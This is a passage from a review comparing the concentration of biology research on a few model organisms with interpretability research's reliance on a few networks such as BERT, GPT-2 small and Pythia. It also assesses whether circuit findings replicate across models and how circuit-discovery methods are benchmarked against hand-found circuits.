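
These results are compatible with those for *Genetics*, because the journal is a small part of biomedicine. All the papers it published in a century would make up only about 2 percent of a sample as large as Peirson's. Geneticists also have unusually strong reasons to use a species with mutant stocks and a good chromosome map, which a researcher studying a parasite or a heart valve may not need. Model organisms can therefore come to dominate genetics while their share of research elsewhere falls. Many critics complained about particular fields, such as the study of how development evolves, and we can't tell from an average over all of biomedicine whether they were right.

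Peirson and colleagues also found that the diversity of organisms stopped rising earlier in papers that acknowledge NIH funding than in other papers, although diversity has begun to rise again in recent years. This fits the worry that funders narrow the choice of organism. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the NIH funds research relevant to human health and fewer species suit that purpose.

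### A few favourites and a long tail

Davies (2007), in *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law*, questioned whether model organisms form a separate class at all. Davies counted the genera (groups of closely related species) in 4,615 papers from developmental biology journals, using the years 1965, 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005. If biologists treated a few organisms as models and neglected the rest, the number of papers per genus should drop sharply somewhere in the ranking. Davies found a smooth decline instead, roughly

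papers = 2,031 × rank^(−1.5),

where the most studied genus has rank 1. This is a power law. Doubling the rank always divides the expected number of papers by about 2.8, so no rank marks a natural boundary between models and the rest.

The formula is only approximate for the most-studied organisms. It predicts 2,031 papers on the mouse and 254 on the clawed frog, but the actual counts were 1,241 and 377. Davies's statistical test found no significant departure from a power law, but this does not show that the data follow one.

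A smooth curve can still be very steep. The mouse and the fruit fly accounted for two-fifths of the papers, and the top ten of the 287 genera for about three-quarters. Ecologists measure this kind of concentration with an "effective number":

N = 1 / Σpᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of papers on genus i. If ten genera had equal shares, N would be 10. Davies's figures give slightly less than 9, so attention was about as concentrated as if nine genera had divided all the papers equally.

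Davies concluded that there is no empirical evidence for a special set of model organisms. That conclusion follows only if model organisms must be distinctly more popular than other species. Ankeny and Leonelli define them instead by what they represent and by the repertoire around them, and publication counts don't measure either.

The count is better evidence on whether organisms attract more research because they are already popular. The leading organisms changed order over these 40 years, whereas they should have stayed in the same order if researchers had chosen each organism with a probability proportional to the number of earlier papers on it. The fruit fly and the zebrafish overtook organisms that had been ahead of them, possibly because large genetic screens had opened up new work, while the chick and the rat gained attention and later lost it. Past popularity may have helped an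 organism, but it did not prevent biologists from switching to others. Davies suggests that biologists become attached to problems as well as to organisms, and often change organism once they have solved a problem.

### Papers changed before grants did

When a field narrows, either researchers or funders may have started it, and the dates of papers and grants can help show which. Farris examined both in neuroscience and animal behaviour, comparing four species that have advanced tools for altering their genes (the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly and *C. elegans*) with other animals.

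In 1997, US laboratories published 53 papers in this area on the fruit fly and 28 on all other insects. In 2017 they published 106 on the fly and 16 on other insects, so the fly's share rose from 65 to 87 percent. Grants also became more concentrated. The National Science Foundation, whose mission includes basic research without obvious applications, made 200 awards in the area in 1997 and 70 in 2017. The four species' share of these awards rose from 17 to almost 28 percent, mainly because awards for other organisms fell.

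The number of papers on other organisms began to fall before the number of grants for them did, and before the period from 1999 to 2003, when the NIH published its list and announced a plan that emphasised medical applications. Farris concludes that researchers, or the reviewers and editors of their papers, started the shift, and that funders and employers later reinforced it. Papers on the rat, the clawed frog and the chicken also declined, although all three were on the NIH list. These animals lacked the gene-altering tools, which seem to have mattered more than being on the list.

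Farris found similar trends for the listed species outside the United States, which makes it harder to attribute the whole shift to American funders. But papers on other insects and other fish did not decline significantly abroad, so something in the American system probably contributed to the shift there.

Farris's paper counts begin in 1990, but the NIH grant records begin in 1995, when awards for the four species were already rising. The order of changes in funding and publication is therefore clearer for the decline of other organisms than for the rise of these four. Publication counts also don't show whether a drop in cricket papers, for example, came from researchers losing interest or from journals rejecting their work.

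Grant applications reflect what researchers want to do more closely than publication counts do. NIGMS (2018), the NIH institute that funds much of basic biology, examined applications for its standard research grant from 2008 to 2015. It received 2,701 applications to study the fruit fly, the clawed frog or the zebrafish, and 152 to study any of 17 rarely used organisms, such as the hagfish and the axolotl. It funded 26.1 percent of the first group and 20.4 percent of the second. With only 152 applications in the second group, its funding rate has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

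Applications to study the three popular animals outnumbered those for the 17 rare organisms by 18 to 1, and awards did so by 23 to 1. Most of the imbalance therefore existed before reviewers made any decisions. NIGMS chose the 17 because few people applied to study them, so the 18 to 1 ratio doesn't represent biology as a whole. The small change between the two ratios still supports Farris's account, though applicants may have avoided organisms they expected reviewers to dislike.

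### Falling support for the worm and the fly

The classic invertebrates and yeast have since lost some of their share of NIH funding too. Yang and Du (2025), in *Reaffirming the value of model organisms in training scientific minds*, searched the titles and abstracts of R01 grants, the NIH's main grant for projects that researchers propose. They compared each organism's projected share of R01 funding in 2025 with its highest share since 2000, and found declines of 69 percent for yeast, 51 percent for the fruit fly and 44 percent for *C. elegans*. These declines would be smaller if measured from a typical year instead of each organism's peak. Yang and Du connect the decline to the NIH's growing emphasis on human relevance.

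In 2015 Michael Wangler and colleagues reported, based on a keyword search, that NIH funding for fruit fly research was falling. According to the *Meeting Report* of the 2016 Allied Genetics Conference, NIH staff then went through verified grant records and found no reduction. A keyword search can miss fly projects because an applicant who describes one in terms of a human disease might not mention the fly in the abstract. Yang and Du's figures could have the same weakness, though the NIH's check came too early to test most of the last decade in their data.

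The NIH found that proposals using model organisms did better than average, but the average covered proposals to every NIH institute. Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, pointed out that a disproportionate amount of model organism research goes through NIGMS. In 2015, NIGMS had an award rate of 29.6 percent, compared with 18 percent for the NIH overall and 13 percent for the cancer institute. Some of the apparent advantage could therefore come from applying to an institute with a higher award rate. The NIGMS analysis avoids this problem by staying within one institute, where proposals using the three popular animals still did somewhat better than the average of 22.9 percent.

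Yang and Du also give a measure of prestige. About 13 percent of the investigators the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports work on yeast, *C. elegans* or the fruit fly, but these organisms appear in only about 4 percent of comparable US papers. The measure is crude because it compares a share of scientists with a share of papers. If the gap is real, research on these organisms may be better, or selection committees may favour familiar organisms.

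### BERT and the study of grammar

The nearest equivalent to these counts in interpretability covers research on grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers, up to the end of July 2025, on what transformers learn about syntax, and recorded 3,074 separate results. Thirty percent of the results came from BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT and its variants together accounted for 58 percent. The four most studied models accounted for 62 percent; these were BERT, RoBERTa, a multilingual BERT and GPT-2, which predicts the next word from the text before it.

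These shares put a ceiling on the effective number of models. BERT contributes 0.30² to the sum. The next three models share 32 percent, and they contribute least if they split it equally. The effective number is therefore at most

1 / (0.30² + 3 × 0.107²) ≈ 8,

close to the figure for Davies's genera. If BERT and its variants count as one model, it drops below 3. Biologists face the same choice, since Davies's figure for the fruit fly covers every species of *Drosophila*. The stricter grouping seems fairer when the question is whether a finding holds for transformers in general, because BERT's variants have so much in common with BERT.

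The figures are shares of results, and one paper can supply many results. In the review's comparison of accuracy across 113 languages, one study provided 77 percent of the scores for grammatical agreement and similar phenomena. So BERT's 30 percent share of results does not mean that 30 percent of research teams chose it.

The number of papers rose quickly after BERT appeared and peaked in 2022. Early papers mostly studied BERT-type models, and later ones mostly studied models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does. Graichen and colleagues attribute the focus on BERT to its early release, its strong performance and its suitability for many research questions, but they do not measure how much each mattered.

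It is hard to tell from dates alone why a publication count changed. For example, the number of probing studies on BERT-type models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. In 2022 Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of the method, which explained that a classifier can succeed even if the model never uses the information the classifier finds. Graichen and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of probing's limits may explain its decline. But researchers were also moving to next-word models over the same period, which would have reduced the number of probing studies on BERT-type models even without the critique.

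The review comes closer than the biology counts to showing that concentration did harm. Of the 337 papers, 69 percent studied only English, and models do worse in languages with less digital support. Most research also dealt with topics that existing tools handle easily, such as parts of speech and agreement. Topics that involve both grammar and meaning, such as negation and what a pronoun refers to, received much less attention, although models generally do worse on them. A reader of the whole literature could easily overestimate what models know. The review cannot show that BERT caused this skew, since convenient tools and plentiful English data would have led researchers to the same choices.

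### Llama, GPT and Mistral at a machine learning conference

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about existing AI models. It scored the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and kept 972 that seemed likely to contain such findings. One language model extracted 1,026 findings from these papers, and a second checked them. At ICLR 2025, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families were the most studied language models. Most findings concerned a single model and a single dataset, although a few covered as many as 19 models. Vision researchers mostly tested models on two image collections, ImageNet and COCO, while language researchers used a much wider range of tests.

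The scoring may exaggerate the attention that famous models receive. Each group of keywords added

w × min(m, c)

points to a paper's score, where m is the number of different keywords from the group that appear, w is the group's weight and c is a cap. The group of model names, which includes CLIP and Llama 3, had a weight of 2 and a cap of 2 for abstracts. A paper that named two of these models in its abstract therefore gained 4 of the 8 points it needed. A paper on a model missing from the keyword list gained none of those points, however good its findings were.

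*Modelpedia* is also a poor guide to circuit research, which needs experiments that change a model's internals. Its GPT family includes closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect, and the catalogue contains almost no findings from such experiments on those models. It also leaves out claims about models that a paper's own authors trained, which excludes toy networks, such as the one that learned modular addition, and most research on planted behaviours.

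Neither BERT's share of syntax results nor the ranking in *Modelpedia* measures how much circuit research relies on GPT-2 small, Pythia or Gemma. To measure that, researchers could record the network and task in each year's circuit papers, and separate papers that extend a published analysis from those that address a new question. If GPT-2 small's share of the new questions rose sharply after Wang and colleagues published their circuit in 2022, that would be some evidence that the circuit steered later research. If its share was already high, convenience would be the likelier explanation. Even a clear increase would not show whether researchers learned less by choosing GPT-2 small, because that depends on how many of the findings also hold in other networks.

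## Replication studies: do findings from standard networks hold in others?

Much of what the field knows about circuits comes from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, so the value of that work depends on whether the same circuits exist in most other language models. Several teams have tested this by repeating the standard analyses on networks with a different random initialization, size, architecture or training history.

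### Extrapolating without common descent

Biologists need a reason to think that a finding in fruit flies will hold in other animals. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, treat the fly as a specimen, a member of the class that biologists want to understand. They contrast it with the equations the mathematician Vito Volterra wrote in the 1920s to describe predators and prey. Volterra chose every term himself, then argued that Adriatic fish resembled the equations closely enough for the results to apply. Ankeny and Leonelli put less weight on membership. They argue that a model organism represents other organisms, and that researchers have to propose and support a claim about how far it does so.

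Levy and Currie describe three ways biologists extend a finding from one species to others. They can examine the other species directly, in which case the first species only suggested what to look for. They can also rely on a rough similarity established by earlier work. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve signal travels in the squid's giant fibre, and they expected the mechanism to be widespread because changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and even algae. The third way is to appeal to shared ancestry, which is safest for an organism's most basic machinery. Levy and Currie regard this third kind of inference as almost unique to biology.

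Two networks trained separately from random weights inherit nothing from each other, but a shared architecture, training objective and dataset could push them toward the same solution. Biologists call this convergence when it happens in evolution, as with the wings of birds and bats. Convergence gives less reason than common descent to expect the details to match. A bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers, for example, while a bird's is feathered. By analogy, separately trained networks should more often share what a part does than how it does it or where it is in the network.

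A model trained to imitate another does not necessarily use the same circuits. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a shallower model trained to imitate it, on two textbook tasks. In the "greater-than" task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT-2 kept 87.7 percent of the circuit's performance on this task, although it has only two of the six heads in GPT-2's circuit. It also lacks the layers in which GPT-2 compares the years, so it must compare them somewhere else. It lost the indirect-object circuit entirely.

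### What would make two circuits the same?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a circuit in one model may correspond to a circuit in another:

- functional, if parts of both models pass the same test of what they do;
- developmental, if those parts appear at a similar point in training;
- positional, if they sit at a similar depth;
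- relational, if they interact in the same way with other parts;
- configurational, if they correspond to similar geometric patterns in the weights or activations.

Trott treats shared function as the minimum requirement and the other criteria as added grounds for confidence. Matching head numbers are not evidence, since training could just as easily have put a function in head 7 as in head 3 of the same layer. Most circuit papers focus on the algorithm, which is not on the list but is roughly the combination of function and relations, meaning what each part does and which parts feed into which.

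Any comparison between models also needs a baseline, because circuit-finding methods can find different circuits in a single model. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this with a copying task in which the model reads A B C D and later A B C, and has to produce D. They used a standard automatic procedure that deletes connections whose removal hardly changes the output. They ran it three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of tokens, which gave 75 circuits. Four of the sets grouped tokens by how common they were in the training data.

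Most sets of tokens shared a core that recovered at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and many connections appeared for only one set, which made the circuits look specialised, but those connections also helped on the other sets. Repeated runs on the same set also gave different circuits. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms in those models.

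Finding a different list of connections in a second model is weak evidence that its mechanism is different, because repeating the analysis on the first model can also produce a different list. Most comparisons between models don't include this repeat analysis as a baseline.

### Same timing, different places

Trott tested timing and position on about the simplest part there is, a head that attends to the previous token. The developers of Pythia had released nine copies of each of four small models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each copy trained from a different random seed. Trott ran these 36 networks on ten English stories, using snapshots from 16 points in training, and scored every head on every sentence by

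R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens and A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that token i gives to the token before it. If a head gives the previous token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention in a four-token sentence, it scores 0.8.

The highest score in each network rose at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks explained 95 percent of the variation. In larger models, scores started rising slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The layer where the strongest heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others, and depths matched poorly between model sizes.

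This is good evidence that timing carries over between near-identical networks, though the 95 percent figure makes it look slightly stronger than it is. All the curves start low and level off, so they would look fairly similar anyway, and most of the snapshots come from the first 1,000 steps, which leaves later timing uncertain. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model's predictions depend on them. As Trott says, this was meant to be an easy case, and findings should at least generalise here if they are to generalise more widely.

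Even within one network, the head that does a particular job can change during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. The main "successor" head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday", lost that behaviour late in training as another head gained it. Performance held steady throughout. A finding that head 6 in layer 4 does a certain job therefore describes one network at one point in its training.

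### Two algorithms for clock arithmetic

The toy network that learned modular addition turned each number into an angle and added the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this algorithm the "Clock" and reports that small changes to a network's design or starting weights can lead it to a different one, the "Pizza". The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

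Averaging works because of a school identity:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2),

and a matching one for sines. The midpoint of the two numbers therefore lies along the line whose angle is half that of their sum, and the network can double the angle to get the answer. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 9 points towards 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 11 and 3 points towards 1, which doubles to 2 as well. Both are correct. But 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and points nowhere.

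For one frequency, the Clock gives a candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), and the Pizza gives it

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In a Pizza network, the extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, and the network then has to rely on other frequencies. Its confidence in the right answer therefore depends on the difference between the two numbers, which researchers can use to distinguish it from a Clock network, where there is no such dependence. Both networks arrange the numbers in a circle, so someone who looked only at that arrangement could easily and mistakenly report that the textbook algorithm had replicated.

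*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, examined a similar question for other mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Two shuffles in a row are always equivalent to a single shuffle, which the network has to predict. In their account, the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the result with every possible answer. This general algorithm carried over, but a group has several suitable families of matrices, and which ones a network learned, and in what order, varied with the random seed.

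Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards and described a different algorithm. In their account, the networks sort shuffles into classes, such as all those that move the first card to third place. If one shuffle does that and the next moves the third card to fifth place, together they move the first card to fifth. A few facts like this are enough to identify the combined shuffle. Wilson Wu and colleagues later found structure that both accounts had missed, which partly reconciled them.

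Random variation between networks cannot explain this disagreement, because both teams described the same kind of network trained on the same task. Researchers have to agree on what a mechanism is before they can ask whether it carries over to other networks, and they struggled to agree even for a one-layer network trained on a task with a complete mathematical description.

### The indirect-object circuit in other language models

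Tigges and colleagues also tested whether larger Pythia models choose between "John" and "Mary" in the way GPT-2 small does. They worked out the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training, then measured each step of it in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters:

share explained = (effect of removing the named heads) / (effect of removing every head that could influence the same point).

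The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that finally select the name. They stayed stable during training even as the individual heads involved changed. Unlike GPT-2 small, the smallest of these models did the task without duplicate-token heads. Heads that lower the score of repeated words hurt performance in GPT-2 small, where they lower the score of the right name, but help in Pythia, where they lower the score of the wrong one.

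This is the best evidence that a textbook language-model algorithm extends beyond its original network. However, it covers only one family of models, which have the same design and training data. With a share of 50 percent, the known algorithm may also leave much unexplained. Tigges and colleagues add that their tasks were easy enough for small models and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

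*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared separate model families, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, and the results look much less consistent. OLMoE is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Xu picked attention heads by their attention pattern, for instance the five that attend most strongly from the end of the sentence to the repeated name, and removed them. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

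| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, percent) | 90.4 | 87.8 | 58.6 |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of attention head mattered most in each model. Xu repeated the analysis on three more tasks and concluded that the method works across models, but that a circuit found in one model doesn't carry over to others.

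The data seem to support the textbook circuit a little more than that. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy, but it cut the score difference between the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95. Wang and colleagues used this difference as their measure for GPT-2 small. S-inhibition heads matter in all three models by at least one of the two measures. The odd result for name movers in Pythia 1B may come from the way Xu selected them. A selection based only on where heads attend could include "negative" name movers like those in GPT-2 small, and removing those would improve performance.

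Xu also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the task, with 13 percent accuracy and a preference for the right name in only 57 percent of sentences. Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name in over 99 percent of their sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent. Something probably went wrong in Xu's GPT-2 run. The three larger models preferred the right name almost every time, so any error may not have affected their results, but it is still a reason to repeat the comparison.

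Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many attention heads a model has to lose before its performance on the indirect-object task falls by 80 percent. The count was between two and five for three Pythia models, and one for each of three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The gap was wider for induction, where the two larger Pythia models had to lose 22 and 28 heads and the Qwen2.5 models between two and six. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values. If this is right, the many newer models that use it would be easier to analyse than their size suggests.

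There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. In Qwen2.5, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so one removal can disable all of them, and the head counts are not directly comparable. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in data and training, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the crucial head is in the first layer. Xu found that removing any five heads from OLMo's first layer badly damaged its ability to continue simple sequences, apparently because that layer first processes the input. Venkatesh's control heads came from middle layers, so they cannot rule out this kind of general damage. Venkatesh also found no working induction heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, where Tigges and colleagues had found them in the indirect-object circuit.

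Other models depart further from the textbook circuit. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma-3-4B, the strongest name-mover candidate recovered only 27 percent of the effect of swapping the names, and three of the top ten candidates showed no sign of copying. Many components of that model seem to contribute weakly to the task. Mamba, which is not a transformer, has no attention heads to compare. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a Mamba model with 370 million parameters gets the right name by shifting the names one position forward and doing the key operations in its 39th layer.

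### Comparing numbers

The greater-than task comes from a 2023 paper by Michael Hanna and colleagues, who mapped its circuit in GPT-2 small. Xu's three models all completed the years correctly 99.6 percent of the time. Removing the five heads that attended most strongly to the starting year lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 69 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 5 points in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo, though the removal did narrow the gap between OLMo's scores for valid and invalid years. Models that behave identically can therefore differ in how much they depend on a few heads.

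*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examines how a more capable model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, picks the larger of two numbers. One head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second. Feed-forward neurons then compare the two within limited ranges, and later neurons combine these local comparisons into an overall result. This result represents the larger number's position, not its value. When the team patched activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3.

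Hanna and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small's orderly representation of numbers helped it compare them, but their experiments struggled to prove it. Hindupur and colleagues settled the question for one other model. They found single directions that encode each number, and they could change the model's answer predictably by moving along them. Their study was not a strict replication, because picking a maximum differs from completing a year, and it doesn't show whether GPT-2 small compares numbers in the same way. Still, studying a different model taught researchers more than repeating the GPT-2 analysis would have.

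### When a model has to choose between a fact and its prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper by Francesco Ortu and colleagues, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy the false answer or recall the true one, and the paper concluded that a few attention heads determine which it does. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). They first had to repair the data, because the prompts for GPT-2 small were supposed to include only facts that the model could recall, but it gave the right answer to just 5,179 of the 10,000.

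Dotsinski and colleagues found that the main findings held in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B with new data. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 percent. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the computation seemed to be spread over more heads, and similar interventions raised the share only from 15 to 22 percent. The researchers could not tell whether Llama's heads are less specialised or whether their tool failed to find the specialised ones. The tool translates activations from the middle of the network directly into word scores, and other researchers have found it unreliable in larger models.

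The finding was also fragile within GPT-2 small. More than half of the prompts were about cars or computers, and many of those contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The intervention made true answers the majority in only three subject areas: cars, computers, and the internet and telecoms. Rephrasing the second sentence as a question raised the share of true answers to about 50 percent without changing any attention heads. A researcher who uses only one style of prompt can therefore overgeneralise from a single network.

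In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind applied the standard techniques to a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, to study how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. According to Venkatesh's summary, the techniques worked, but the team understood only part of what the components they found were doing. This supports using the techniques on large models, but it provides little evidence about whether circuits found in small models also exist in large ones.

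### Induction heads: the part and its job

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, have replicated better than the other textbook components. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and usually at similar depths. By definition, they also work with previous-token heads. Trott counts these similarities as a match on four of the five kinds of correspondence.

Researchers disagree about how much induction heads matter for in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues gave them a major role even in large models, while Yin and Steinhardt credit function vector heads with most of the ability to learn from worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt's study compares measures and is also a replication across 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

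Yin and Steinhardt identified function vector heads with prompts that contained ten worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average on correct prompts:

function vector score = P(right answer after the replacement) − P(right answer before it).

In a hypothetical case, if the replacement raised the probability of "cold" as the opposite of "hot" from 0.05 to 0.20, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt. The team compared the top 2 percent of heads on this score with the top 2 percent on induction. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. Even so, function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so an experiment that removes "induction heads" can easily remove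 some function vector heads too.

In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples, but function vector heads became relatively more important as model size increased. The causal evidence for induction heads had come mainly from small models, which contained both kinds of head but were a poor guide to their relative importance in larger models. The largest models tested, at seven billion parameters, are still small by current standards, so the trend may not continue unchanged.

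Induction heads may still be necessary earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more powerful mechanism. The alternative, that function vector heads combine induction with something else, fits poorly with the damage done by removing the ones that show little induction. Researchers could test the stepping-stone idea by preventing induction heads from forming during training and seeing whether function vector heads still appear, which removing heads from a finished model can't show.

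### How far each finding travelled

The results can be sorted by what survived in another network.

| Finding | Other networks | What carried over | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Nine seeds of four Pythia sizes | Attention pattern and timing | Layer |
| Modular addition | Same task, altered design or seed | Circular arrangement of numbers | Sometimes the algorithm |
| Indirect-object circuit | Larger Pythia models | Most of the algorithm | Individual heads |
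| Indirect-object circuit | OLMo and OLMoE | Some head functions and the method | Which heads matter most |
| Greater-than circuit | Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE | The behaviour and the method | Heads, and how essential they are |
| Fact against prompt | Pythia 6.9B | Specialised heads | More heads involved |
| Fact against prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Competition between the two answers | Much less specialisation found |
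| Induction heads | 12 models in three families | Function and rough depth | Importance for learning from examples |

When a network has less in common with the original, the part of a finding that still holds tends to be less specific, roughly as convergence would predict. The pattern is loose because each team set its own standard for what counted as the same result. Tigges and colleagues tested whether known types of attention head explained most of an effect, and found continuity. Xu applied a much stricter test, whether the same type of head came first with a similar effect size, and found no continuity.

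Nearly all of these studies also tested tasks that were already standard. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, describes the indirect-object task as the most replicated in circuit discovery. Tigges and colleagues took their four tasks from earlier papers because small models could do them and there was already some evidence of how. Venkatesh chose three circuits for similar reasons, and leaves open whether the results apply to behaviours such as deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field, uses induction heads as the case study in three chapters but still lists generalisability among the open problems.

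Replication probably looks more successful than it would on a fair sample of behaviours, because a task tends to become standard after someone finds a clean circuit for it in a small network. A behaviour with no clean circuit there is less likely to get a first paper, so there is less likely to be a finding to replicate. A better test would be to choose behaviours before anyone has looked for their circuits, then analyse each one in several unrelated networks.

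The networks are not a representative sample either. As Trott points out, developers release models for their own research or commercial reasons, and few publish several seeds or snapshots from training. Pythia has both, so researchers often use it to check whether a finding holds outside GPT-2 small. Trott did, as did Xu and Venkatesh and the teams led by Tigges, Makou, Dotsinski and Yin. Pythia is now a standard subject too, so finding a circuit in both it and GPT-2 small is still only limited evidence that the circuit exists in other networks.

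## Method tests that use textbook circuits as the answer key

Researchers also use the standard circuits to test faster ways of finding circuits. Nobody knows the correct circuit for most behaviours, so researchers usually run a new method on a task that people have already analysed by hand, such as the indirect-object task, and check whether it finds the same parts. This gives a few old results a lot of influence over which methods get used, because researchers may never try a method on anything else if it fails to reproduce them.

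### ACDC and the circuits people had found by hand

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set the pattern. They divided circuit research into three steps: choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, choose the units to analyse, and patch activations until only the necessary parts remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It works backwards from the output, one connection at a time, replacing what each connection carries with its value on a prompt where the behaviour is absent. It deletes a connection for good if

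D(model, circuit without the connection) − D(model, circuit with it) < τ,

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, which together covered all five types of component in their circuit. On the indirect-object task, one run kept nine attention heads, which were enough to do the task and were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed.

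ACDC therefore produced almost no false positives in these runs, but it missed a lot. It found nine of the 26 heads (35 percent) in one circuit and 68 of the 262 connections (about a quarter) in the team's version of the greater-than circuit. It did not find the "negative" name movers, which lower the right name's score, and Conmy and colleagues listed this among its limitations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for both tasks, which is more than Conmy and colleagues claimed.

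The team also compared methods across many thresholds, using a score called the AUC. This is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the reference circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC scored 0.87 on indirect objects and 0.85 on greater-than. Subnetwork Probing, which uses training to find which parts of the model it can switch off, scored 0.82 and 0.81. But when ACDC used each task's own measure instead of the KL divergence, its scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46.

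Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence partly because it recovered circuits that people had already found, though it has other advantages, such as working for any next-word task. Their reasoning is direct evidence that the textbook circuits influenced how researchers designed a tool as well as how they graded it.

### When the answer key is incomplete

Nobody has shown that the hand-found circuits are complete or free of irrelevant parts, and Conmy and colleagues warned that their "ground truth" probably had both faults. They also had to fill in details. Wang and colleagues had described classes of heads and the links between classes, so Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next, which helped produce a reference circuit of 1,041 connections. For greater-than, they included only some of the connections into one group of heads, because the full set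 would have made up more than half the circuit.

A hypothetical example shows how an incomplete answer key can make a method look worse than it is. Suppose the reference circuit has 26 heads and a new method returns 30, of which 20 match. Its precision, the share of returned heads that are in the reference, is 20/30 = 0.67. Its recall, the share of reference heads that it found, is 20/26 = 0.77. Now suppose that 5 of the 10 extra heads do belong to the circuit, so the benchmark was wrong to count them as mistakes. The true circuit then has 31 heads, and the method's true precision is 25/30 = 0.83 and its true recall is 25/31 = 0.81.

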